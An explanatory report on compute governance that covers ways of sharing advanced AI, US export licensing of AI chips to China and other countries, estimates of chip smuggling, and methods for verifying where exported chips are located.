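# Using compute governance to limit the risks of sharing advanced AI

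## What sharing AI means and why compute is a point of control

Compute governance means monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments already do some of this by limiting exports of AI chips, funding public supercomputers and subsidising computing time for researchers outside the big technology companies. When a country or company shares advanced AI with others, it spreads the benefits but also lets more people misuse the technology or compete in building the most powerful systems. Controlling the hardware AI runs on is one way to reduce these risks while spreading more of the benefits.

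"Compute" is computing power for AI and, by extension, the specialised chips that supply it. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers kept paying for more compute because it reliably produced more capable models.

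Once training ends, the model's weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model to get answers or actions from it, which engineers call inference. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips by the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues, so someone who steals or downloads the weights doesn't need an industrial facility to use them. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, does require such a facility, and so does serving it to millions of people, because that takes many copies. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and the combined work of research and training.

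### Ways of sharing AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The study divides these efforts into sharing the resources that go into AI, such as compute, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing money, through cash transfers, a portion of company profits or a global fund. Compute governance applies mainly to resources and access, because sharing money doesn't directly transfer chips or models, although the recipient may spend it on either.

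Ways of sharing AI can be ranked by how much control the provider keeps. The provider keeps the most with hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's machines and users send it requests over a network, as with ChatGPT. The provider can read the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

Renting out compute lets the customer do more. The customer gets time on chips in someone else's data centre and can train a model there, adapt an existing one, or run a model whose weights they already have. The provider usually doesn't know what the customer is computing, but it knows how many chips they are using and for how long, and it can cut off their access.

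Exporting chips moves the hardware itself. Until the chips ship, the seller and its government can decide who gets them, which kind, and how many. After that, the buyer physically holds the chips and may resell them or rent them to someone else.

A developer can also place a model's weights on machines that a partner abroad owns or operates. The partner's users get the model from a nearby data centre, but the developer depends on the partner's security and on whatever technical controls the developer built in beforehand. Publishing the weights is the fullest form of sharing, because anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it without going through a provider.

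This order is approximate. A developer whose model runs in a partner's well-secured data centre may keep more control than a chip seller whose processors have gone missing abroad. Weights come after chips because people can make unlimited copies of a leaked file, but not of a lost chip.

### Reasons to share, and two risks

The case for sharing is strong, and any safeguard has to be weighed against the benefits it would prevent. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income per head in low-income countries. They think sharing could speed up growth, improve health care and schooling, let more countries help shape the technology, and serve the diplomatic and commercial interests of the countries that lead in AI. Some sharing also lowers risk directly. AI that helps defend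 computer networks or detect disease outbreaks protects the country that shares it too, and the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit. Markets may also spread much of the technology without deliberate sharing efforts, since people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2.

The study also describes, however, two ways sharing can raise risk, one of which is misuse. Advanced AI may help governments run intrusive surveillance and help states or private groups develop weapons, including biological agents. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how likely this is. But such harm would cross borders, and it could fall hardest on poorer countries with less capacity to respond.

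The other risk is more dangerous competition. Shared compute or know-how may bring new developers to the frontier. That is partly the aim, but with more rivals close behind, each developer has a stronger reason to cut safety testing short and release early. On the other hand, a country that is confident it will share in the benefits has less to fear from losing the race and may decide not to compete. Which effect is stronger depends on what the giver shares. A promise of money or finished products does not change the gap between leader and follower, while technology that narrows the gap may tempt a follower into a race it would otherwise have skipped. According to the study, the harm from misuse and this sort of competition could outweigh the international benefits.

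Both risks are worse when the party sharing AI cannot take back what it shared. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another at almost no cost, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model after publishing it cannot recall it. Renting out compute creates a less obvious version of this problem, because a customer who trains a model on rented chips and downloads the weights still has them after the provider withdraws the chips.

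For shared compute, Dennis and colleagues propose two technical safeguards. Cloud companies could classify their customers' computing jobs to check that nobody is using shared machines to train a high-risk model. If that gives too little assurance, chip makers could equip future chips with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which report or limit how a chip is used. The researchers add that these mechanisms need much more research before anyone knows whether they are feasible and what drawbacks they have. Both safeguards rest on the idea that hardware is easier to control than any other input to AI.

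### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for that idea. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and find that compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure, and that its supply chain is unusually concentrated. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write in their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that it is healthy for readers to suspect a tilt towards the interests of AI developers.

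Large AI facilities are detectable because they are enormous and give off a lot of heat. In 2024 the paper described AI supercomputers that drew dozens of megawatts. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now draws 1,246 megawatts. Outsiders can estimate the size of these sites without the owner's help. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, analysts followed a campus in Inner Mongolia on satellite images from the first land clearing in October 2023. They judged a building to be running when its structure was complete and the images showed coloured smears at its cooling towers, a sign that the fans were moving. By August 2026 they counted three working buildings, with an estimated 170 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

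Public coverage of AI data centers is growing fast. The 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. More than half of the world's AI compute is still missing from the public data. A spinning fan shows that a building is running, but it doesn't show what the building is computing or for whom.

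Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. It is also rivalrous, since computing power that one user is using is unavailable to anyone else. According to Epoch AI, even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Because the power to exclude goes with possession of the chip, a provider that shares compute by renting it out keeps that power, while one that exports chips gives it up.

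Compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their specifications compared. Analysts often convert different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on.

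The inputs to this arithmetic are inexact because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and most of Epoch's ranges for them span a factor of about two. The size of a training run also does not determine how dangerous the resulting model is. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which surpassed human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins after a training run of fewer than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed.

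The last property is the concentrated supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The fast memory inside AI chips comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. A country that loses access to these firms struggles to replace them. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. But the advantage may not last. In the same analysis, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

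All four properties are strongest for large-scale training and for services with millions of users. They are weak for a single copy of a finished model on a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues argue for oversight of development partly for this reason, since nobody can reliably find every place where a model is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that compute is easier to govern than data, but finds that the main policy instruments assume, without demonstrating it, that compute can be governed with existing tools.

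### Three uses of compute

What can a government do with this hold over hardware? Sastry and colleagues name visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building and running large AI systems. For instance, a government might require cloud companies to report very large customers. Some useful signals are fairly unintrusive. A data centre operator already knows how many chips a customer uses, when they use them, and how much internet traffic they generate. Traffic can help show what a cluster is for, because serving a model to the public needs a constant flow of it, while training mostly reads data stored on site. But more reporting also creates more chances for private or commercial information to leak.

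Allocation means changing who has compute and for what purpose. Most sharing of compute is allocation. Examples include subsidies for university researchers, discounts for start-ups in poorer countries, and a common pool modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members jointly pay for machines that none would build alone. Export decisions are also allocation, on a much larger scale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

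Enforcement means responding when somebody breaks a rule. The simplest response is to stop supplying them with compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using allocation for enforcement, by making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a scheme of safety regulation. More ambitious ideas build the rule into the hardware. For example, chips that can form fast connections with only a small number of others would be hard to assemble into a training cluster. No such chip existed when Heim and colleagues described the idea. They also warn that a company, regulator or authoritarian state with such tight control over compute could abuse it.

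How much of this a giver can do depends on the way it has shared. Without extra safeguards, the position is roughly as follows.

| Way of sharing | What the giver can still see | What it can still limit | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Accounts, requests and answers | Who uses the model, how much and for what | All access, at once |
| Rented compute | The customer, the number of chips, hours and traffic | Customers, quantity and terms of use | The chips, but not a model already trained and copied out |
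| Exported chips | The sale and the declared buyer | Type and number, before shipment only | Future deliveries and support |
| Weights on a partner's machines | Whatever the partner or the software reports | Whatever the contract and built-in locks allow | The service, if the developer kept a means of shutting it off, but not a leaked copy |
| Published weights | Download counts at best | Only the supply of compute for running the model at scale | Nothing |

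## Export licences for AI chips

The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers. Each licence allows a set number of chips to go to a named buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. Most advanced chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but US export rules apply to them wherever they are because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. A buyer may need a second licence to send them on to another country.

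### From chip to licence

Suppose a company wants to sell H100s abroad. It first has to find the chip's category on the US control list, which depends mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) counts each of these as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs about 990 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 1,979 trillion single operations. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same. If a chip's results differ, the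 exporter has to use the highest. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for data in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, but this speed doesn't count towards TPP.

In October 2023 BIS set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that fell below the threshold. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, which puts its TPP near 2,400. But Nvidia gave it very fast memory. A chip serving a model to users (inference) spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so the H20 was arguably better at inference than the H100. TPP is therefore a poor guide to how useful a chip is for inference, though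 it is a reasonable one for training. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on where the chips are going. BIS sorts countries into groups by risk. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and every sale of an H100 to these countries requires a licence. The requirement also covers most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for national-security and missile-technology concerns. These include the Gulf states, which have negotiated their own terms for buying chips.

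Whether a seller needs a licence also depends on who owns the buyer. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, which might otherwise order chips from a country where no licence is necessary. The test is where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, just as it would to supply Alibaba in China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that BIS published that November, treats this requirement as existing law and builds on it. The test's weakness is that it considers only ownership, so a company with its headquarters in Singapore passes even if its loans and all its customers come from China.

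If an exporter needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults other government departments. The outcome depends largely on which review policy applies. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will refuse unless the applicant can show an unusually good reason. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its facts and may approve it with conditions on, for example, data centre security, resale, or who may use the chips.

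### Quotas for countries

The most ambitious plan for sharing chips through licences was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in its last days, in January 2025. It placed every country in one of three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo would normally be refused licences. Each other country, including India, Brazil and Poland, got a quota of 790 million TPP for the three years to the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer, didn't count towards the quota.

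A country could get more chips through approved data centres. Operators that met BIS's security standards could apply for a status that let them install chips without counting them against the national quota. Big American cloud companies with this status had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside the group of allies. The framework thus steered most countries towards compute that a vetted company would own and run.

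It also included the first US export control on model weights. Without this control, a developer could have sent a finished model to a country that was not allowed to import the chips needed to train it. The control applied to closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt because a licence is pointless for a file that anyone can download.

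If one developer had all 50,000 H100s in the quota and ran them at 40% of their 16-bit peak, it could reach the weights control's threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months. The quota would therefore have let a government train a model covered by that control, but only by putting three years of imports into one cluster.

Nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked. Chip companies and several US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights.

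### Selling H200s to China

The next major rule eased exports to China, the country the controls were chiefly meant to restrict, instead of setting quotas for friendly and neutral countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026, and moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

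The memory limit closes part of the gap the H20 exposed. BIS also restricted the new policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design another chip just below the limits to qualify.

BIS caps the total TPP of a product shipped to China at half the total shipped to US customers for domestic use since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. This ceiling rises with past American demand for the product and, unlike the framework's quotas, doesn't depend on what the recipient could do with the chips.

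Exporters must also certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US customers. The rule contains no method for checking this. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed a method and found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200 stock at current prices would leave American buyers short. Worldwide sales of Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, had been low since early 2025.

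The remaining conditions deal with the product and its users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. The buyer must describe its physical security and its customer checks, which must keep military and blacklisted users from accessing the chips remotely. If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and six other countries. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application.

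Some of these conditions are much easier for BIS to enforce than others. A laboratory can test a chip before it is exported. Once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, BIS depends on what the buyer reports about its customers. To enforce the condition on weights, BIS would also have to know which models were trained on which chips.

BIS quickly approved large numbers of chips for export. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Companies requested more chips than the three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations estimated would outweigh China's own production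 until at least 2028.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included licences for Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance (the creator of TikTok) and Tencent (a games and messaging company). Subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. Each of these Nvidia licences exceeded the basic three-year quota that the Diffusion Framework would have given India. The US Department of War lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. The committee also says some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that may be fronts for smuggling.

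Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. The records, dated May 11, 2026, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. One obstacle was the Chinese government's block on imports, which it eased in August for some deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the two companies had US permission for up to 100,000 chips each, but that most of these chips had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

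Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter it reported in November, and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, gives a personal estimate that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025. If he is right, that is less than 5% of the number BIS approved. So far, decisions in Beijing have mattered more than the upper limit set by the American licence.

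### Licences for five more countries

While legal sales to China stalled, officials in Washington worried about chips that reached Chinese companies through other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required sellers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these five because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to places or users the US government has not approved. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export system. The rule also restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

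Companies with an American parent are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided that the seller reports the shipments. A Malaysian company that wants its own cluster must wait for a licence and may not get one, while an American cloud provider can build a cluster nearby without a licence and rent out time on it. The recipient may end up with as much computing power either way, but the cloud provider can cut off access. This helps limit misuse, but it is a serious drawback for a government that wants AI it can run without the US government's permission. The drawback falls on four middle-income countries that would be natural candidates for benefit sharing.

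The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. Without the presumption, a designer could describe a powerful AI chip as something harmless and have it made abroad.

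The five-country licences are more selective than the Diffusion Framework because they don't apply to most countries, but they are also less predictable. Under the framework, the Indonesian government could have looked up its quota and planned around it. Now Indonesian buyers have to apply for a licence and wait for BIS to decide.

### How many chips get diverted

Smuggling is hidden, so every estimate of it relies on incomplete evidence. Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early attempt for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They combined public evidence in a probabilistic model, which takes a range of plausible values for each unknown and produces a range of totals. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a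 median of about 140,000.

For one of its inputs, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. From this, CNAS estimated a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. The figure could be too high, because several sellers may have been advertising the same chips or chips they didn't have, or too low, because large buyers are unlikely to shop on public websites.

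Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as missing or diverted, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then allows for undetected smuggling, which gives a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the AI compute in China, and a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of the range is roughly the documented total, so everything above it depends on a judgement about how much smuggling goes undetected.

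Customs records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Smugglers who lie to Malaysian customs but declare their goods on arrival in China would produce such a gap, but so might differences in how the two countries classify goods or record those that only pass through. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also used trade data, along with Chinese government and company records, and identified purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia as likely routes.

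Other evidence is harder to interpret. In November 2026 researchers reported traces of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify under the January rule, but a Chinese developer could have rented them in another country, which was generally legal at the time.

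These studies are less independent than they look. Juniewicz wrote both of the Epoch AI analyses, Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS paper, and all of them draw on a small pool of leaked documents, court papers and trade records. Still, it would be hard to explain all the evidence unless hundreds of thousands of chips had been diverted. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 diverted chips for 2024 and 2025 together, enough to fill one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

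In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald, drawing on press reports, describes a Bangkok firm called OBON that received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared those figures would have had reason to ask where the servers were going. The charges are unproven, but Grunewald finds the same pattern in most of the known cases, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for.

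Even a full audit may not settle what happened. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it found about 86,000 and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and no charges were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The 50,000 chips that Nvidia initially couldn't find are more than Grunewald's estimate for all the licensed H200s in mainland China.

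Risky buyers can get chips through licensed sales as well as through smuggling. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be empty and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist.

### Do licences slow AI development?

One argument that export controls constrain Chinese AI developers is that Chinese companies badly want American chips. They applied for millions of H200s, which are older and weaker than the chips American companies now buy, and some have apparently paid smugglers for others. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle. Domestic chips did not fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Why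 China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Huawei's target of 400,000 AI chips for 2025 as too low for training at the largest scale. The chips had many defects, and Huawei's output was spread over so many developers that none could easily assemble a giant cluster.

This is good evidence that the controls make compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but weaker evidence that they slow AI progress there, because developers with fewer chips may use them more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the first US rules. V3 performed close to the best American models of the time, but we can't know what DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many chips.

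Leaks make the effect even harder to measure. If Epoch AI's median is right, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and strict enforcement would have left it with roughly 1.3 million. The controls as BIS has enforced them have therefore been much weaker than the controls on paper, and a study of their results can't show how well stricter ones would work. The January rule might have provided a test of looser controls. All 879,000 approved chips would have increased China's compute by more than 40%, but Grunewald's figure of 40,000 would have increased it by about 2%.

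Critics argue that the controls backfire by speeding up Chinese chipmaking. When Nvidia can't sell its best products in China, Huawei and its competitors get customers they would otherwise have had to compete for. Those customers pay for better factories, report faults and adapt their software to Chinese hardware, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Sales figures fit this account. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41%.

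But market share can mislead here, because the Chinese share rises when the US government keeps Nvidia's chips out, even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. China had also been subsidising its semiconductor industry for years before the controls began in 2022. And when Washington offered H200s in 2026, Beijing held most of them back, which suggests that it now wants to protect its chipmakers whether or not American chips are available. Supporters of the backfire argument can reply that Beijing learned not to rely on American suppliers because of the controls. The evidence so far isn't enough to separate these explanations.

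In the next few years, extra demand can't help Chinese chipmakers much, because they are short of advanced memory and manufacturing equipment, which the United States and its allies restrict separately. Over a decade, guaranteed customers could help them a lot. Licences are therefore most useful to a government that expects the next few years to be decisive, and riskier for one that expects a long competition.

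## Checking where exported chips are

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but Tao Burga of IFP explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The article cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

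Exported chips are hard to track partly because they change hands so often. According to Tavenner, a chip may go from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. BIS looks for signs of diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from companies and its own visits to buyers. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes from such evidence or through their own investigations, but hundreds of thousands of chips have probably been diverted.

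Location verification means establishing where a chip is after someone has bought it. BIS could then check that location against the licence. Most recent interest is in a method that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal, or "ping", sent over the internet.

### How a ping limits distance

The method needs landmark servers, which are computers at known places, and chips that can prove their identity. A modern AI chip holds a secret number, its private key, that never leaves the chip. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. This is a simple case of attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running.

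A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. The chip can't have prepared its reply early, because it didn't know the number, and a chip with a different key can't have answered for it.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

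The signal travels to the chip and back, so it covers the distance twice:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. In that time, a signal can travel about 800 km through fibre, there and back, so the chip is within about 400 km of the server. Shenzhen, the Chinese electronics hub, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

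Some connections are faster than ordinary fibre, such as radio signals, which travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator would therefore use the vacuum speed, because no signal can travel faster. The limit for a 4-millisecond reply then rises to 600 km, which still easily rules out Shenzhen. With slower replies, the choice of speed can affect whether a location is ruled out.

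| Time until the Singapore server gets its reply | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at light speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal travelled faster than it does in fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

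The last row doesn't show that the chip has left Singapore. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. All of this makes the chip look further away than it is, so the test can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away. Operators can reduce this problem by placing landmark servers close to where the chips should be, repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply. They can also use several servers, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

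*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that chip companies could probably check where exported chips are with software alone. It estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Grunewald's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, in Transformer, describes the same method and adds that developers have already demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips.

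### Satellites, inventories and inspections

GPS is much more precise than timing a reply, but IAPS considers it easier to fake. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, so the regulator has to trust both the signals and the report, and the owner of the chips may be able to interfere with either. With a ping, the landmark server makes the measurement itself. A dishonest owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. Satellite signals are also weak inside a building full of metal cabinets.

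The fullest comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They sorted the options into physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

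The researchers judged each method on four criteria. Roughly, a method is verifiable if a regulator can confirm its answer, accurate if the answer is close enough to be useful, secure if a cheat can't easily forge the answer, and repeatable if the regulator can check again later. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also did on verifiability or accuracy.

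Inventory tools illustrate the security problem. They can help an honest company keep track of thousands of chips, but a dishonest one controls both the chips and the records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), another IAPS study, suggests having an auditor direct a live video tour of the data centre, which costs less than a visit. But the owner can stage the scene or use AI to fake the feed.

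A physical inspection is harder to fake, and an inspector doesn't need to see every chip. Nvidia at first couldn't find 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. If they were really missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chips, chosen at random from the full list of serial numbers, would have had about a 1% chance of finding all ten, or (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10. A short visit can therefore expose a large diversion, provided the inspector has a complete list and the owner has no time to prepare.

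With enough warning, owners can fool inspectors. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, describes how a company can pass an audit with non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Counting servers won't expose this, but having the chips sign a random number will, because a replica has no genuine key. So the two methods that passed CSET's test work better together than either does alone.

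### Pings against inspections

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The main advantage of pings is that the same landmark servers can test more chips at little extra cost, while an inspector has to travel to every site and return for every later check.

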